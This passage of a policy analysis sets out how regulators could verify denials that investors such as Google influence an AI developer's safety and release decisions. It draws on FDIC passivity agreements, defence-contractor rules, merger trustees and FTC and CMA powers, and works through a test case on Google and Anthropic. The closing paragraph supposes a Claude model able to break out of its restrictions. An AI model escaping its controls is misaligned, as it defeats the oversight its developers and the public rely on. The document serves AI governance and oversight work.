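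The coal case may also make denials about safety less informative. The judge wrote that good intentions do not excuse a breach of competition law. Suppose Google urged Anthropic to delay a dangerous model, and the delay helped Google sell Gemini. A plaintiff could describe that as a competitor using its stake to restrict supply. Google's lawyers would have a reason to deny any influence over Anthropic's safety practice, even if Google had used that influence to make a release safer. Passivity commitments raise a similar difficulty. The Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc* records that Vanguard promised not to urge any company to take a particular course to reduce emissions. An AI developer that made an equivalent promise about safety could no longer press an investee to test its models for longer.

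### Reasons to credit a denial

There is a reasonable case for believing most disclaimers. Large companies deal with the same regulators for decades. If Google or Microsoft lied to the CMA, it could lose its credibility in every later inquiry, and individual employees could be prosecuted. The CMA can also demand internal documents that might expose the lie. These risks are a strong reason to believe precise factual statements, but a weaker reason to believe broad ones such as OpenAI's. The CMA rejected OpenAI's statement and, as far as the published decision shows, penalised no one.

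Competing investors provide a second check, but mainly on commercial favours. If Google got Anthropic to favour Google's cloud, Amazon and Microsoft would probably notice, because they would lose business. They would be much less likely to notice a private request from Google to shorten a safety test.

The investee also has its own reasons to stay independent. Anthropic sells Claude through three competing clouds, and Amazon's customers might hesitate to rely on a model that Google could steer. When the CMA began its Amazon inquiry, Anthropic said that none of its investors diminished the independence of its governance. Its commercial interests make that claim more plausible, because a company that profits from independence will try to preserve it. But they don't make the denial stronger evidence, since a company that had lost its independence would be just as keen to appear independent.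 In the Birch example, the investee's commercial interests justify starting below 30%, but they don't justify letting the denial lower the figure further.

Wanting independence can also lead an investee to reveal influence, as OpenAI did once it wanted better terms from Microsoft. An assessor who has received a denial should therefore ask again when the investee is renegotiating with its investor. The investee may exaggerate, but its answer can show which documents to request.

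## Verifying a denial of influence

No authority has published a review of an AI developer's internal documents that looked for an investor's influence over safety. The steps below borrow from competition authorities, bank regulators and the US defence department, which have all checked whether investors are as passive as they claim.

### A procedure in six steps

The assessor first asks Alder and Birch separately for every agreement between them, including side letters, amendments, waivers and emails that changed a term. Comparing the two sets shows whether either company left something out. The agreements reveal formal rights, such as advance notice of a launch, and terms that tie money or chips to a date. A regulator with compulsory powers can demand them, but an analyst can use only the contracts that a listed company publishes, often with redactions. The US Securities and Exchange Commission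 (SEC) can ask the company for an unredacted copy. This step misses informal understandings, and it can miss promises to third parties, such as Google's guarantee to the landlord of Anthropic's data centre in Kentucky.

The assessor then builds a log of contacts about safety. For past contacts, a regulator can demand messages, calendars and meeting notes. For future ones, each company keeps its own log of who spoke to whom, when, and about which decision. A request that appears in Alder's log but not in Birch's needs explaining. Engineers at the two companies may talk every day about running Birch's models, so the log should cover only contacts about safety decisions, plus all contacts between senior executives. Few authorities could force companies to keep such a log except as part of a settlement. The log will miss phone calls that nobody records and questions that people don't recognize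 as safety matters, such as one about a launch date.

A regulator can also reconstruct the contacts between an investor and a developer afterwards. The CMA found that during the crisis over Altman's dismissal, only one Microsoft executive dealt directly with an OpenAI director, and only a few times. It cited Microsoft documents dated February 2024, three months after the crisis, so this account of the contacts may be Microsoft's own reconstruction.

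Tracing decisions is the most informative step and the most laborious. The assessor samples Birch's safety decisions and collects every draft of the launch plan, the test plan and the approvals. For each change of date, the assessor finds out who made it, what reason they gave, and whether anyone at Alder had been in touch. This can reveal a request from Alder, or a manager who cut the tests because of Alder's sales event without being asked. It cannot reveal a delay that the safety team wanted but never proposed. The assessor needs compulsory powers or Birch's full cooperation to do this.

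An assessor who traces only a sample of decisions may miss the influence. Suppose Birch has made 20 release decisions and Alder changed three of them. An assessor who traces six at random has a 32% chance of missing all three. Tracing ten reduces that chance to 11%. But some influence leaves few written records. If tracing an affected decision reveals the influence only half the time, an assessor who traces ten decisions has a 41% chance of finding nothing, and one who traces all 20 still has a 12.5% chance. With so few decisions, it is worth tracing them all. If that costs too much, the assessor, not Birch, should choose the sample.

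Private interviews can reveal what the drafts leave out. The most useful people to interview are often testers and launch managers, including those who have left. Specific questions work better than general ones. For example, an interviewer might ask when someone first heard the launch date, and whether anyone has ever given an investor's wishes as a reason for refusing more time. Regulators can compel testimony, although a witness may bring a lawyer and the company will usually want its own there too. Other assessors depend on volunteers. Interviews fail when people are afraid to talk or loyal to the company, or when a team is so small that the company can guess who talked.

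After that, named people sign statements about what they know firsthand. Alder's executives state that they made no request about the date, and the head of Birch's safety team states that nobody cited Alder's wishes when refusing more tests. A statement detects little by itself, but it makes the signer check that it is true, and a regulator can punish a false one. Regulators sometimes enforce reporting duties. In 2021 the CMA fined Facebook £50.5 million, almost all of it for withholding required information about whether it was keeping the newly bought Giphy separate. Statements fail when the wording is vague or when a lawyer signs for people who would have refused.

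Finally, after each new deal, the assessor redoes only the steps that the deal affects. This requires dating each finding and listing the events that would reopen it. After a new chip contract, for instance, the assessor would re-examine dependence and the next few launches. Repeating the full review after every amendment would be impractical because the terms can change before a review ends. The CMA's Microsoft inquiry ran for almost 15 months, and the companies changed their computing agreement six weeks before it ended.

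### How American bank regulators check passive investors

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits and supervises many banks, has the closest existing procedure to this one. It generally presumes that anyone who buys between 10% and 25% of the voting shares of a listed bank has acquired control. The buyer must give notice and go through a review, or rebut the presumption, often by promising to be passive. Large index funds pass 10% because customers keep buying them.

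For years, the FDIC monitored funds' compliance with their passivity commitments by relying "primarily on periodic certifications" from the funds themselves, McKernan (2024) wrote in *Monitoring Covered Fund Complexes' Compliance with Passivity Commitments*, a memo to his fellow FDIC directors. He proposed outside audits. The board split, and one member, Michael Hsu, objected that the FDIC should not divert staff to watching investors when its main job was supervising banks, according to American Banker's *FDIC board debates, then withdraws asset manager control proposals*.

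Vanguard accepted a stricter regime that December. Under the FDIC's *Investor Passivity Agreement* (2024), Vanguard may not seek a board seat, propose directors, or threaten to sell shares to get its way. It may not try to influence a bank's lending, prices, personnel or new products. The agreement also gives the FDIC ways to check:

- Vanguard keeps detailed minutes of every meeting with a bank's directors or senior managers for seven years, and hands them over on request.
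- It reports a breach of its own compliance procedures within 60 days of discovering it.
- Each year it sends a signed certification and a list of any deviations from its promises.
- Its internal auditors check compliance annually, and an outside auditor does so every third year.

A breach of the agreement can lead to enforcement action. But either side can leave on 120 days' notice, and the first outside audit is not due until December 2027, so the strongest of these checks has no record yet. Nearly all the evidence comes from the investor. The auditor examines whether Vanguard's controls work as designed, and nobody has to ask the banks whether they changed a decision because of Vanguard. A version for AI developers should put duties on both the investor and the company it invests in.

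The agreement still lets Vanguard vote and talk to managers, so Vanguard could influence a bank without giving it instructions. Chief executives "carefully watch the policy pronouncements" of their biggest shareholders, according to *Statement of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra, Member, FDIC Board of Directors*. If a bank manager read Vanguard's website and drew conclusions from it, no meeting minutes would record that.

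The FDIC asked BlackRock to sign on the same day as Vanguard, but BlackRock replied that the deadline of 10 January 2025 was unrealistic, Banking Dive reported. It was still negotiating that February, after two extensions (Johnson and Brush, 2025, *BlackRock hopes to end dispute with FDIC over bank stakes*). BlackRock had a reason to keep negotiating, because investors classed as passive avoid the strict rules for owners of banks. Google would gain no comparable benefit from promising to be passive at Anthropic, since no AI law imposes duties on an influential minority investor. A regulator who wanted such a promise would have to offer something in return or get new powers.

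The Federal Reserve, which supervises the companies that own banks, relies more on numerical limits. A company that has a "controlling influence" over a bank becomes subject to banking regulation. Under rules adopted in 2020, the Federal Reserve presumes such influence based on the investor's voting shares, in tiers that begin at 5%, 10% and 15%, and nine kinds of relationship, including board seats, shared managers and business dealings (Sullivan & Cromwell, *Federal Reserve Adopts Final Rule for Determining Control*, 2020). For an investor with 10% of the votes, the presumption applies if its dealings with the bank reach 5% of the bank's annual revenue or expenses. At 15% of the votes, the limit falls to 2%. Covington's *The Federal Reserve's Final Control Rule* (2020) explains that the dealings are measured only against the bank's revenue and expenses, not the investor's, because a contract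 that is trivial for a large investor may be vital to the bank.

Applied literally, these limits would not cover Google, because it has no votes in Anthropic. If the tiers counted all shares, Google's 13.7% would put it in the middle tier. Anthropic's expenses exceeded $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so a limit of 5% of expenses would be a little over $2 billion a year. Google's computing contract averages $16.5 billion a year, far above that limit, so Google would have to show that it had no controlling influence.

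Numerical limits are easy to apply, and investors know them in advance, but they produce little evidence about conduct. According to Goodwin (2020), formal proceedings are rare because investors treat the presumptions as firm limits and arrange their deals to stay below them. An AI investor could likewise stay below a limit by routing its chips through another supplier.

American securities law has a weaker test of whether an investor is passive. Investors with more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares can file a short disclosure form only if they are not trying to influence control of the company. In 2025 the SEC explained that pressing managers to change a policy could make an investor ineligible for the short form, as BlackRock told its own shareholders. The disclosure rules don't cover non-voting shares, so they don't apply to Google's or Amazon's current shares in Anthropic.

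### Defence contractors and merger trustees

American companies that handle classified information are subject to a stricter regime, called foreign ownership, control or influence. A company is considered to be under such influence if a foreign investor has the power, "whether or not exercised", to affect its management or operations in ways that could endanger secrets. This test is close to the CMA's idea of material influence. The companies must disclose foreign shareholders, debts, contracts and income, and report important changes.

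If the Defense Department finds a risk, the remedy depends on how much power the investor has. For a small investor with no right to a board seat, a board resolution that keeps it away from classified work may be enough. A foreign owner with more power may have to accept American outside directors whom the government has approved, or hand its votes to American proxy holders. Under the stricter arrangements, the contractor needs approval for visits to and from its foreign owner, keeps records of them, and follows a plan for monitoring emails and calls. The contractor reports on compliance every year. If the government takes away its clearance, the contractor loses its classified contracts.

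This is the best model for a log of contacts, because it covers the company that might be influenced as well as the investor. It has not always worked well. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the Defense Department could not ensure its oversight was sufficient. The agency in charge did not systematically collect or analyse information on contractors' foreign business dealings. To be effective, a reporting rule also needs people with time to read the reports.

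Competition authorities often use a monitoring trustee, usually an accountant or consultant, when two companies have promised to stay separate or to sell a business. The companies pay the trustee, but the authority approves the choice and receives the reports. A trustee can see drafts, attend meetings and question staff for months without publishing anything. A trustee at Birch could read each launch plan as it changed, which would be much more reliable than reconstructing the changes two years later.

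The companies under scrutiny pay the trustee's fees, which is an obvious weakness. The law also limits when a regulator can impose a trustee. In 2007 a European court struck down part of an order that would have made Microsoft pay for a trustee with independent access to its staff, documents and source code, because the European Commission could not delegate its investigative powers in that way. In merger cases, by contrast, the companies agree to the trustee because they want their deal approved.

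Relying on a company's own reports can be worse. In 2009 Microsoft promised the Commission that it would offer Windows users a choice of web browsers, and the Commission left Microsoft to report on its own compliance. From May 2011 to July 2012 about 15 million users did not see the choice, and Microsoft's reports did not reveal it. The Commission fined Microsoft €561 million in 2013. Microsoft blamed a technical error, and such errors can make a signed report wrong even if no one lied.

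### Who could order a check of AI developers now

Several authorities can already demand most of the evidence, but each needs a legal reason that has little to do with investors and safety.

| Authority | What it can demand | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FTC, through a study | Agreements, documents and written answers from any company it selects | Slow, and mostly confidential |
| FTC, through its 2026 inquiry | Documents and sworn testimony about safety incidents | Concerns consumers, not investors |
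| CMA | Documents, answers and witnesses | Needs a possible merger |
| European Commission | Information from developers, and access to their models | Must concern duties under the AI Act |
| State attorneys general | Documents and testimony | Need a suspected breach of state law |

The best precedent is the set of orders the FTC sent for its study of AI partnerships. The FTC asked about the agreements, decisions on new product releases, oversight rights and the topics of regular meetings, and gave the companies 45 days to answer. Those are the right questions for the first three steps, so the FTC may already hold evidence, up to 2024, on whether Google or Amazon discussed release dates with Anthropic. Outsiders can't tell, because the published study was about competition and the law forbids the FTC to publish trade secrets. New orders could ask the same companies about testing, thresholds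 and incidents.

The FTC's current inquiry is about safety, but it concerns risks to consumers rather than the partnerships (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that in October the FTC demanded documents from both companies about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, and that it plans to send demands to other organisations later. The demands run to more than 50 pages each, and the FTC intends to question senior executives under oath (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, citing Axios). If the FTC asks an executive why a test ended early, it could also ask whether an investor wanted it to end. If the later demands go to Google, Amazon or Microsoft, the FTC could compare the investors'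 messages with the developers'.

The CMA has shown that compulsory notices work. The reference numbers on Microsoft's documents run past 606,000, so Microsoft seems to have handed over a very large collection. The CMA can now fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide turnover for failing to answer a notice properly. But it can use its merger powers only to examine a possible merger. Google's $10 billion purchase of shares at Anthropic's listing might allow the CMA to use those powers until about March 2027, if it thought the purchase had added to Google's influence. The shares carry no votes, so the CMA would need a reason other than voting rights to think so.

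Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can request documents, evaluate models and appoint independent experts to help. It can also fine a developer that gives incorrect or misleading answers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission would have to tie its questions to a duty in the act. It could reasonably ask who approved a release and whether the risk assessment was complete. A general question about Google's side letter would be harder to justify, unless the Commission had signs that an investor had affected the assessment.

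State attorneys general have broad powers to investigate deception. California's also enforces SB 53, which forbids a developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how it manages them. A false claim that no investor had affected a safety test might fall under that rule, although no court has decided the point. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection laws, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Such lawsuits can produce internal documents, as Musk's did, but only on subjects relevant to the case. The attorneys general of Delaware and California have a more direct reason to ask OpenAI about shareholders' influence over safety, because they set the conditions that limit it.

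### What outsiders can do without compulsion

Outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, test models for dangerous abilities with the developer's permission. Unlike ordinary analysts, they know when they received a model, how long they had to test it, and sometimes when the developer planned to release it. An evaluator that got three weeks instead of the promised six could publish that fact, if its contract allowed. But it would rarely know why the time was cut, and a developer that objected could stop inviting it. Before testing starts, evaluators should therefore negotiate the right to publish these dates.

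Analysts can use public records to build a timeline that compares launches, delays and changes to safety policies with contract amendments, payments and the investor's own product events. A pattern in the timing is only a lead, because developers and cloud companies tend to announce things at the same few conferences each year. Analysts can also put identical, specific questions to the investor and the investee. "Did anyone at Google learn the launch date before 1 March, and did anyone there ask to change it?" is much harder to answer evasively than a general question about influence.

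Staff who help outsiders have only partial legal protection. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It doesn't protect an employee who tells METR or a newspaper. Federal law protects employees who report suspected securities violations to the SEC, and a company may not use a confidentiality agreement to stop them. This protection could cover an employee who reports a false statement about investors in Anthropic's prospectus. EU law now protects workers who report breaches of the AI Act and, in limited circumstances, those who disclose them publicly.

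An employee who thinks an investor got a test shortened is much safer telling a regulator than a researcher. But if the investor broke no law, the employee's report may not be protected. Contracts can also keep people quiet. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticise the company.

Outsiders should be careful about promising secrecy in return, because an evaluator that receives a legal demand may have to hand over its notes, including the names in them. The FTC is expected to examine the evaluator METR as part of its inquiry, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*.

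### Testing one claim about Google and Anthropic

Suppose Google and Anthropic both state that Google has no influence over when Anthropic releases a model. Taken literally, this is probably false, because Google supplies chips and a late delivery could delay a model that needed them, even if nobody at Google intended that. The claim worth testing is that Google could not get Anthropic to choose a different release date than it otherwise would.

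The assessor would need these documents:

- The side letter of August 2024 and any later version, without redactions. They would show whether Google's consultation right covers model releases, and what the two blacked-out rights are.
- The computing contract of March 2026 and its amendments, especially the delivery dates, the penalties for lateness and Google's freedom to serve other customers first.
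- The funding agreement, for the revenue targets attached to Google's money and the dates on which Google checks them.
- The agreement to sell Claude on Google's cloud, for the notice that Anthropic must give before it launches or withdraws a model.
- Every draft of Anthropic's launch and test plans, the safety team's approvals, and the related minutes of the board and the trust.
- Google's strategy papers about Anthropic, its launch calendar for Gemini, and messages from the executives who deal with Anthropic.

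The sample should include every major release since November 2024, when the CMA decided that Google had no material influence. The most informative releases will be those whose dates moved and those that fell close to a Gemini launch, a Google sales event, a revenue target or a contract negotiation. The assessor should also include the month-long training pause that Anthropic disclosed in October and any finished model it held back. Releases in which Google had no obvious interest provide a comparison. If their dates moved just as often and for the same reasons, Google probably wasn't the cause.

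If Anthropic schedules its launches around Amazon's sales events as well, it may be acting like any supplier with large distributors. The companies would still have influence, but it would come from selling Claude rather than from owning part of Anthropic.

| Finding | What it would do to the claim |
| --- | --- |
| Google pressed for another date more than once, and Anthropic refused and lost nothing | Support it strongly |
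| Google's only contacts about dates were to prepare its cloud for the launch | Support it weakly |
| Anthropic could replace Google's next chip delivery within weeks | Support it, by showing little leverage |
| Google has a right to be consulted on release dates | Weaken it slightly |
| A Google paper discusses using chips or money to affect a launch | Weaken it a lot |
| A launch plan gives Google's wishes as the reason for cutting a test | Refute it |
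| A date moved after a request from Google, and the drafts contain no other reason | Refute it |

Google has to know the launch date of another developer's model in advance if its cloud is to offer the model that day, so early knowledge by itself shows very little. Evidence that someone planning a Gemini launch knew the date would matter more, because that person, unlike an engineer preparing servers, doesn't need it.

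Finding no request from Google would not confirm the claim either, because Google may never have wanted a different date. The best supporting evidence would be a disagreement that Anthropic won while it still needed something from Google. If there was none, the assessor can ask Anthropic's capacity planners what they would do if Google's next delivery came three months late, and check their answer against what other suppliers could provide. On the public evidence, the claim looks weakest on this point, because the extra computing power Anthropic found in the third quarter of 2026 was expensive and apparently came mostly from SpaceX.

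The FTC is the authority best placed to run this check, since it has already sent orders to both companies and could ask for everything on the list. Anthropic and Google could also appoint a reviewer themselves. That would be quicker, but the reviewer would need to be free to choose which decisions to trace and have the right to publish the result.

### Hard cases

Executives can settle a launch date in an unrecorded conversation, but diaries and phone records may still show when they spoke. Suppose Birch's launch plan changed in six of the last 50 weeks, and Alder's chief executive called Birch in the week before ten of those 50. If the calls had nothing to do with the changes, about one of the six changes would follow a call by chance, and the probability of four or more doing so would be about 1%. But chief executives talk more when a launch is near, which is also when plans change. The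 assessor would have to compare launches at the same stage, and with so few launches the answer may remain unclear.

Influence is even harder to detect when an investee anticipates its investor's wishes, because there is no conversation to find. Launch plans and interviews may show that Birch's managers had Alder's calendar in mind. If they don't, preventing the influence may work better than trying to detect it. People who approve safety delays can't defer to Alder's sales events or revenue targets if they don't know when Alder holds the events or checks the targets. Birch could keep those dates from its safety team and from whoever hears the team's appeals. Its chief executive would still know them, so the arrangement helps only if the chief executive has to give written reasons for overruling the team.

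Trade secrets are a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a weaker reason not to collect it. The CMA's heavily redacted decision on Microsoft shows the drawback of secrecy. For each kind of safety decision, an authority could instead publish a short verdict stating whether it found influence, found none or lacked the evidence to decide, without revealing launch plans or prices. The assessor also has to keep each company's papers from the other. Alder competes with Birch, so a careless review could give Alder the same release dates that first worried the assessor.

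A strict ban on contact would block useful cooperation. Google can't protect Anthropic's model weights in its data centres without discussing security with Anthropic. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour and published the results, which a ban on contact between rivals would have prevented. A better approach might follow the Vanguard agreement, which allows conversation but forbids pressure. Named safety staff at both companies could tell each other about security flaws, test results and incidents, and log each exchange. They would not discuss prices, chip deliveries or launch dates.

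The rule on launch dates needs one exception. If Google's engineers discover that a new Claude model can break out of its restrictions, they should be free to urge Anthropic to delay its release. Google might profit from the delay, so the engineers could put the warning and their evidence in writing and send a copy to a regulator, who could judge whether the danger was real.
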